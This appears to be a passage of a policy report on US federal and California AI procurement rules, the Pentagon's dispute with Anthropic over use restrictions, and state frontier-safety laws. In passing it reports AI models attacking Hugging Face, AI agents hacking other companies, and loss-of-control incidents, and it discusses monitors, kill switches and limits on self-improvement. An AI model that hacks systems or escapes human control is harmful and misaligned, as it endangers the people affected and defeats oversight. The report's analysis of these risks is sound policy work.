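**Notice of weaker guardrails.** The seven-day duty to report weaker guardrails also covers changes that materially increase bias or degrade performance or truthfulness. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice isn't an advance warning.

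Suppose an integrator sells an agency a chatbot that runs on a developer's servers. On 1 March the developer loosens a filter on hacking questions because it was blocking too many harmless ones. On 10 March the developer's tests show that the model now produces working attack code more readily, and the developer tells the integrator the same day. The integrator must notify the agency by 17 March, sixteen days after the change. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the integrator evaluated it, and the negative effects it found. The agency can then suspend the chatbot.

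If the developer had run no tests, nobody would have identified the problem and no notice would be due, so the duty is most burdensome for the suppliers that test most. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, which could include asking how they test, but this requirement is much vaguer than a deadline.

A more capable model doesn't trigger the notice by itself, because replacing a model with one that is far better at hacking weakens no guardrail if the filters stay the same. Under a separate provision, before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions at once, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If an outside provider controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange early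 access. An agency that gains an extra model, as agencies did with GPT-5.6, gets no such window.

**The government's own tests.** The clause Will quotes lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Zava adds that the government can test the system as users have it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is a stronger check than any card because the buyer chooses the tests and doesn't have to trust the developer's own account.

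An agency can also leave this right unused. Agencies that struggle to review a FedRAMP package are unlikely to write good safety tests of their own. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried instead that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means and that officials could use the term to reject a company they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts had.

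**Records of agent actions.** If an agency gives an AI agent a task, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and the models that handled the work. The duty covers only what the system records. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it does not prove that the agent behaved well.

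**Precedence over vendor terms.** The clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button or using a website. The March draft combined this precedence with a licence for any lawful purpose, and together they could have overridden a developer's own limits on use. Without that licence, the clause should override a developer's acceptable use policy only where the policy contradicts a specific provision. Agencies therefore request a use policy under M-26-04 and then sign a contract that may override parts of it.

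Precedence could also affect safety monitoring. Service providers may access government data only as needed to perform the contract, and the contractor must delete the data when the contract ends. A developer that wanted to keep agencies' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, as Anthropic did with its most capable models, would have to argue that performing the contract requires it.

**Flow-down.** GSA's AI contract clause passes only to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM, so handling government data alone doesn't bring a subcontractor under it. The clause has a narrow exception for fully open models, which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* defines as those whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. Most well-known "open" models don't qualify because only their weights are public. An integrator that runs one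 of these models on its own machines has no subcontractor to pass the foreign-control terms to, so it seems to be responsible for the model's origins itself.

The penalties for violations are modest. If the government terminates a contract because of a violation, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25 per cent of the affected order. For a developer with billions in revenue, losing the government's business would matter more than that payment.

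### Which terms touch severe risks

All of these rules mainly concern data, accuracy and neutrality, but a few of their terms could help a buyer learn something about severe risks or act on them.

| Term | Where | What a buyer could get | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and mitigations of the model | M-24-18 | An account of dangerous abilities and safeguards | OMB replaced the memorandum in 2025 |
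| Model or system card | M-26-04 | Results of weapons or cyberattack tests, if the card has them | The developer chooses the contents |
| Kinds of output that filters block | M-26-04 | Whether the model is meant to refuse weapons questions | Must relate to truthfulness or neutrality |
| Red teaming before release | Energy clause | What the developer tried to make the model do | Only on request |
| Changes to safety policies | Energy clause | Warning before a change takes effect | Only if it is likely to affect outputs the government uses |
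| Changes to guardrails | GSA clause | Notice that safeguards are weaker | Comes after the change |
| Government safety tests | GSA clause | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests | Shows little about the model without its safeguards |

None of these terms requires a developer to run a frontier safety test or adopt a frontier safety framework. The Energy Department's red-teaming term, for example, calls for a description of the testing "performed", so a developer that performed none could comply by saying so. An official might then refuse the product, but the term does not require that.

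The GSA clause has a different limit, which is that its tests apply to the product as deployed, with the safeguards on. To measure what a model can do, developers often weaken the safeguards first, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An agency whose chatbot refuses every test question learns that the filters blocked those questions, but not what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting around the filters. The government examines those risks through a separate scheme, which a June 2026 executive order made voluntary.

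The agency's test still has some value, because most people who misuse a chatbot will be using the safeguarded version, and a filter that fails for an agency will probably fail for others on the same model. If an agency found such a failure and the developer fixed it in the shared model, every customer would benefit. This would be a rare case in which a buyer's requirement for its own product improved safety for people outside the contract.

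### Do requests for system cards spread the practice?

OMB's request for cards now applies to every vendor that offers an LLM to a civilian agency. It may have led developers to write cards they wouldn't otherwise have written, or agencies may mostly be collecting documents that were already public.

Asking for a card arguably spreads the practice of writing one. The request applies no matter who built the model, and agencies must also ask about models inside larger products. The leading developers need no prompting, but a small firm that has adapted another company's model to process insurance claims may never have written down how it tested the result. The request gives the firm a commercial reason to do so, and integrators a reason to press for it. Once the card exists, private buyers could start asking for it too, as they seem to have done with accessibility documents under Section 508.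 A false card would also carry legal risk if the agency has made the card material to payment.

There is stronger evidence that M-26-04's request for cards mostly matched existing practice. Vought describes cards as something vendors already produce and notes that few vendors produce all three kinds. FedRAMP was willing to accept links to published cards in 2024, more than a year before M-26-04, which suggests that cards were already common among the developers agencies wanted. For those developers, the request probably changed as little as the software attestation did for companies with mature security programmes.

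M-26-04 also sets no minimum content for cards. It mentions what they "often" include and lets the developer decide what to put in, so a two-page summary and Anthropic's long system card would both satisfy the request. The Energy Department's clause is no stricter, since it accepts documentation of "known risks", and a company can comply without looking for others.

The request has probably made model cards slightly more common among smaller suppliers and integrators and had almost no effect on the leading developers. That is disappointing if the concern is severe risk, because the models most likely to help with weapons or cyberattacks come from the few developers with the most computing power. A firm adapting a model for insurance claims usually has no severe-risk tests to report.

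A better argument for the request is that it makes a card harder to abandon. A leading developer rushing to release a model might be tempted to delay or skip the card, and a federal sales team that needs it would have a reason to object. However, M-26-04 doesn't require publication. A developer could give agencies a card in confidence without publishing it, and outside researchers would lose the document that lets them check the developer's claims. Making cards material to payment could also backfire, since lawyers who worry about liability tend to cut the candid parts.

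No public count of cards before and after December 2025 seems to exist, so much of this is inference. The strongest evidence of federal influence would be a developer that sold to agencies without a card and published its first one after March 2026, the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. New sections on political neutrality would also show that federal buyers can influence the content of cards, though on a subject OMB cares about and not on severe risks. Any influence may be temporary. If OMB lets M-26-04 expire in December 2027, a company that writes cards only for federal buyers will have little reason to continue unless its private customers have also started asking for them.

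## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

Most of the purchasing conditions described so far require suppliers to protect data, write documents or report changes. In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon instead pushed Anthropic to give up two limits on what the military could do with Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

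### The contract and the two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which separates undisputed facts from disputed ones. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the High level. A month later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

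The military's version of Claude had a looser usage policy than the commercial version. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and strikes it without a human decision.

Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor or a newspaper.

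### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, made this general policy by ordering an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services. GSA's March draft of its own AI clause contained nearly the same licence.

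Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could resolve his concern about reliability, but his concern about surveillance would remain unless the law changed.

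When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. After that, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is a necessity. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

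### The designation and the order to agencies

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude in its accounts department.

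Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI, and took the company off its schedules, the standing contracts from which agencies buy. It later put Anthropic back on the schedules. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

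Anthropic received the formal designation, dated 3 March, the next day. Michael justified it in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On the morning of 4 March, he also emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026 alone. Losing only the agreement would have cost Anthropic little, but the designation also put at risk its sales to other companies that supply the military. Anthropic estimated that it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 corporate customers contacted it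 in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The estimates are Anthropic's own, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, which go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
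|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage information technology, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation |
| What the Pentagon can exclude | The supplier's products in national security systems | The supplier's contracts, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
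| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin had already blocked the § 3252 designation and both social media orders on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had retreated from its theory that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining justification was distrust of the company, which Lin traced to Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it. Those constitutional rulings covered the Pentagon and the civilian agencies that had acted on Trump's order. Lin also found that Hegseth had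 no power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and that eight of the civilian agencies had exceeded their legal authority by ordering an end to the use of its products. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier.

In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges differed at the May hearing, where Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

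In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision to exclude the company. He cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, past instances in which they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. He rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented.

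The judges split partly because they applied different statutes. A principled refusal fits more easily under "any person" who might "manipulate" a product than under an "adversary" who might sabotage it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. The judges also disagreed about the facts. Katsas gave weight to Claude's refusals, whereas Lin found that in the main example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had fixed the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

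On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business, including sales to defence contractors for their civilian work.

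### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgement of its terms may be biased.

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services, so these companies presumably accepted the "any lawful use" wording. Under that wording, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit how the military uses the AI. A developer could still train its model to refuse some requests or add technical safeguards, but its contract couldn't forbid a lawful use.

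The Pentagon's March instructions allowed 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended at the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was then close to finishing the move for classified work, and that officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Replacing Claude took a little longer than planned, but the department had other models to use.

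The punishment may have frightened some of the other developers into complying. But the eight may have given up little that they wanted, since Hegseth had claimed in February, before he punished anyone, that the other vendors "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. A group of OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers' position and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

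### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026 President Trump extended the approach across defence and intelligence agencies. According to Tillipman, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 requires them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This also applies to contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor.

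The memorandum gives agencies a simpler tool than a supply chain designation. To designate a company, an official must find in writing that it poses a risk and that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and must notify the company. Under the memorandum, the test is whether the company's conduct fits government policy, so an agency doesn't need to suspect sabotage. The phrase "where the law allows" should keep some protections in place, and Lin's ruling suggests that a court would object if an agency used the memorandum to punish public criticism.

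The word "pattern" is ambiguous. It might cover refusing the same contract term in several negotiations but not refusing a term once. A developer that wants to keep its federal business would have to guess what counts, and the safest choice is to accept the government's wording. An integrator has reason to be even more cautious, because it could lose its contract over a dispute between an agency and the developer behind its product.

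### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a software company shouldn't be able to overrule them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

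Amodei had conceded in his February statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that a supplier may still decline to sell for some purposes, and the buyer may go elsewhere. He offered several times to help move the Pentagon to another vendor. On this view, the Pentagon had every right to end the contract but did not need a designation.

That answer is good but incomplete, because the Pentagon also worried that Anthropic would let it down partway through an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December that the department could call to request an exception if it needed to cross one of the limits. No commander would want to wait on that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during a live operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no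 objection to that use. Clearer contract terms or a different supplier would have resolved much of this.

The Pentagon also maintained that the limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the limits would have restricted the department very little. The disagreement is about uses that the two sides would classify differently. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and a capable model could combine such records for millions of people at once. Amodei would probably call that mass surveillance, while a government lawyer might call it lawful. The contract's definition would decide whether that use was allowed,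 which is why both sides fought so hard over the wording.

Anthropic's supporters also argue that penalties like this one will make developers afraid to adopt any safety commitments. Anthropic warns in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what counts as a risk.

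The appeals court replied that Anthropic lost its place for rejecting a term, as any bidder might. That is unconvincing because the consequences went beyond those of a lost bid. Winning bidders aren't normally barred from using a losing bidder's products in their work for the same customer. However, the briefs' evidence of deterrence consists mostly of predictions by people with a stake in the outcome, and confirming them would take a developer admitting that it dropped a commitment out of fear.

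### Which commitments the dispute touched

The Pentagon's demand concerned only use restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a model. The Pentagon didn't ask Anthropic to change its process commitments by skipping a test, withholding a system card or revising its frontier safety framework. Anthropic loosened that framework in the same month, but the framework was not part of the contract dispute. Before the military uses a new Claude model, cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and compare its behaviour with earlier models and with human responses.

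The two kinds of commitment were still connected. Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by citing Claude's behavior in Anthropic's tests. A developer that tests carefully will sometimes learn that its model isn't fit for a purpose. A ban on use restrictions removes one way to act on that finding, though the developer can still warn the buyer or refuse the sale.

The September ruling brought Anthropic's development of Claude into the dispute. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, the power to block requests, and the usage policy. The Pentagon had objected to the usage policy, and Claude Gov already lacked the power to block requests. The D.C. Circuit emphasised training when it explained why Claude might not "perform as needed and intended". The judges described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values and to refuse to help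 make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if a trained refusal can support a finding of supply chain risk, the same reasoning could apply to any of them. The ruling doesn't forbid such training, and the Pentagon would still need to make the formal findings each time. It may never want to, since its officials presumably don't object to models refusing to help the public design nerve agents. Still, developers now face legal risk over a safety practice that also protects ordinary users, as well as over contract wording, which is worse for safety than losing the two limits.

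### Purchasing pressure in the wrong direction

Anthropic didn't give way, contrary to what the simple arithmetic in the first section would predict. Dropping two sentences from a usage policy would have cost almost nothing, and refusing put billions at risk. The company evidently valued the limits themselves, or worried about what its staff and other customers would think if it abandoned them. Purchasing pressure can fail when a developer cares about a commitment, whether the buyer wants stricter or looser safeguards.

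The Pentagon got what it wanted by changing supplier. Purchasing can therefore weaken safety practices as well as support them, since a buyer needs only one supplier willing to follow a practice or to go without it. A developer's limits still apply to the products it sells, but they no longer protect people affected by the contracts it has lost.

The government is also an unusually unstable source of support. The software attestation ended after a change of administration, but the Pentagon turned against Anthropic's two limits without one, after accepting them for about two years. A future administration could use the tools in the June memorandum to demand more testing. Tillipman suggests that seeing how Anthropic was treated has already made other developers more willing to welcome the government's voluntary testing scheme. But developers who test to please the government might stop if it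 lost interest.

Other purchasers can reduce the harm from a federal risk designation. California now plans to review these designations instead of accepting them automatically, and Anthropic's commercial revenue grew quickly during the dispute, though Lin's injunction had protected much of it. The quality of Anthropic's models also helped. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it. A developer whose model was easier to replace would have been much less able to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

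## Purchasing rules in California and outside the United States

A month after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, California set out to use its own purchasing in the opposite direction. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26*, which calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". In September he signed another order, on severe risks from the most capable models, which contains no purchasing provisions. California is a useful case because the same governor used purchasing to address one problem and not the other in the same year.

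### What vendors would attest to

Order N-5-26 gave the Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for state contracts. Companies seeking state business would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against misuse of their technology. The order lists three topics:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
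- models that display harmful bias, or that lack the governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, human autonomy, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

Explaining a policy, as California vendors would have to do, is more demanding than agreeing to a fixed list of practices, which is what the withdrawn federal software attestation required. Officials could compare vendors' descriptions of their safeguards, but the order sets no standard for those safeguards and names nobody to check them. Lying could be expensive under California's own False Claims Act, but an honest description of a weak policy would satisfy the order's wording.

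None of the three topics covers severe risks. A developer could truthfully certify on all three by describing its image filters, bias tests and surveillance rules, without ever having tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The term "human autonomy" appears in a list of civil liberties, so it seems to refer to personal freedom rather than loss of control over AI.

The order's wording didn't force this omission. It introduces the three topics with "including but not limited to," and its general aim of protecting public safety would easily cover weapons. The departments could have recommended a certification on frontier safety testing without new authority. They could also have recommended one for companies that don't sell AI, since the directive isn't limited to AI vendors, as *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* points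 out.

The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the two departments will issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the company. Newsday traced this provision to the Anthropic dispute, although the order covers only "new" designations and Anthropic's was already in place. In *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb suggested that a company with a federal risk label could treat California as an alternative market, subject to legal challenges.

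The order also asked for reforms to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This exclusion could have more force than the certifications, because a company might lose all its state business and a judge would already have established the facts. But it would apply only after the harm had occurred, and only if somebody had sued and won.

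### What became of the certifications

California's executive order gives agencies 120 days to recommend certification requirements for AI vendors. Newsom would then decide whether and how to put them into contracts, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explained in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Some early accounts made the order sound further along than it was. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, for example, said agencies had 120 days to "roll out" the requirements. Daniel Kim, who spent years in state government, liked much of the order but expected a lot of it to be hard to carry out (*California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*).

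The deadline was 28 July, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*. The departments do not seem to have published any recommendations. The order didn't require publication, so they may have sent them to the governor privately. In late August, the state's guidance for its buyers, *GenAI disclosure and contract language*, still listed only the older terms. When Newsom summarised his record in his September order, he described N-5-26 as protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy in AI purchasing, and did not mention certification.

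There is no public sign that any vendor has attested to anything under the order, so predictions about its influence remain untested. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, expected California's terms to affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. Ropes & Gray suggested that larger companies might copy the requirements into their own contracts and that smaller ones might use them as a credential. Accessibility documents seem to have spread that way under Section 508, but California's vendors don't yet have an equivalent document to show other buyers.

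### The terms California already uses

The state's working rules on generative AI require less of vendors than they did two years ago. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) had six questions for bidders, covering the model and its number of parameters, the owner, the product, its uses, its subject area, and how the vendor made sure that it didn't harm people in decisions about matters such as housing, credit and health care. No question covered the tests the developer had run.

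In 2025 the state abolished even this form, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Bidders now only have to notify the state if they will supply generative AI or use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or contract performance. Bidders that fail to do so can be disqualified.

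The department making the purchase does most of the checking. Under the state's contracting manual, the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), the department's chief information officer must confirm that a purchase can go ahead. Contract managers then watch for biased, inaccurate or invented output, and for AI that the vendor hasn't disclosed. Departments assess low-risk purchases themselves, while the Department of Technology reviews riskier ones.

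The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) apply when the risk rating is moderate or high. They require the vendor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the training data and the output, and to share the measurements and underlying data when the state asks. The state can audit the quality of the training data at any time, with reasonable notice.

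This audit right goes further on paper than most of the federal terms, but a leading developer is very unlikely to hand over the data behind a general-purpose model. The provisions therefore make more sense for a vendor that trains a system specially for the state. They also concern the quality of the data and the answers, so the state could not use them to learn whether a model has dangerous abilities.

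California made its largest known AI purchase of the year at the end of June, before the certification deadline. Its agreement with Anthropic lets departments, cities and counties buy Claude at half price, with free training and technical support. The federal government was treating the company as a supply chain risk at the time (The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026)). Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, said the purpose of the agreement was to use the state's purchasing power to make new tools easy to buy, "fast and for the best price" (the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026)).

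The state therefore used its bargaining power on price a month before its departments were due to recommend what safeguards to ask for. According to StateScoop, the state will judge each use of Claude case by case under its existing AI policies. California could still add a certification by amending the agreement, but a buyer has the most influence before it signs. The state probably lost little by signing first in this case, because Anthropic already publishes much more about its models' severe risks than a certification on the order's three topics would have revealed, but the next supplier on the same terms may not publish as much.

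### Severe risks went to the legislature

California addressed severe risks through a general law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they sell to the state. Developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

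SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the earlier bill would also have imposed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 covers only developers.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty under the law, so its promises have legal force, like an attestation in a contract. But as with system cards, the developer largely decides what to test and report.

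In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment of AI. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that SB 813 sets up a system for independent verification organisations to assess AI models, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois had gone further in July, with a law requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California's new laws seem not to require frontier developers to submit their safety documents to the verifiers, because nine days after signing them Newsom asked for advice on whether to require this.

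He made the request in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September after reports that people had tried to make bioweapons with AI products and that AI agents had hacked other companies. The order set deadlines in 2027 for putting the two laws into practice and asked for recommendations on four changes to state law:

- Large frontier developers would have to host independent verifiers in their laboratories for regular audits.
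- Verifiers would check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
- Every frontier model would need a "kill switch", which verifiers would test on a continuing basis.
- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The last of these addresses a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may well have fallen outside that definition.

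Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals that go beyond the order. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

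| Measure | Whom it binds | Subject | Who checks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-5-26 certifications | Companies selling to the state | Illegal content, bias, civil rights | Nobody named | No published recommendations |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Frameworks, risk reports, incidents | Attorney general can sue | In force |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | Competence and independence | State agency | Signed, with main deadlines in 2027 |
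| November proposals | All AI companies, with some powers aimed at the most dangerous models | Testing, containment, shutdown | Independent testers and the state | Awaiting legislation |

The November proposals are still only recommendations, as the certifications would have been. The difference is that legislators, developers and critics can read and debate the proposals.

### Why purchasing for one problem and law for the other

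A state at odds with Washington has a legal advantage when it acts through purchasing. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought a national AI policy that would override many state laws, but it told his advisers not to propose overriding a state's rules on its own procurement and use of AI. The website State of AI reports that the White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 kept this exception. Newsom signed N-5-26 ten days later. A governor can also direct state departments to change their purchasing without waiting for the legislature.

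The exception doesn't remove every conflict. A developer that sells to both governments may have to explain to California how it reduces harmful bias, while promising federal agencies under M-26-04 that its model doesn't favour an ideology. One model could probably satisfy both, but federal agencies might use a candid explanation written for California as evidence against the developer. It would be safer for the developer to give a vague explanation, which would defeat the purpose of asking for one.

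Purchasing conditions are a weaker protection against severe risks than law. A developer that sells mainly to consumers could ignore the state's conditions, and those conditions would be unlikely to cover the research computers where it might lose control of a model before release. A dissatisfied buyer can only stop buying. If California canceled its Claude agreement, every other customer would still have the model. Only a government using its legal powers can order a company to shut a model down for everyone.

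The three topics in N-5-26 are much better suited to purchasing rules. If a state agency uses a biased model to screen benefit claims, the agency itself harms the state's residents, and a condition on the product it buys can prevent that harm.

California's frontier safety rules are more exposed to federal preemption because the state set them by law rather than through procurement. Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum. If Congress instead overrode SB 53 but left state procurement alone, a contract condition on frontier testing would be one of the state's few remaining tools. It would reach fewer developers than SB 53, but N-5-26 already leaves room for it. California has shown no sign of preparing such a condition.

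### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

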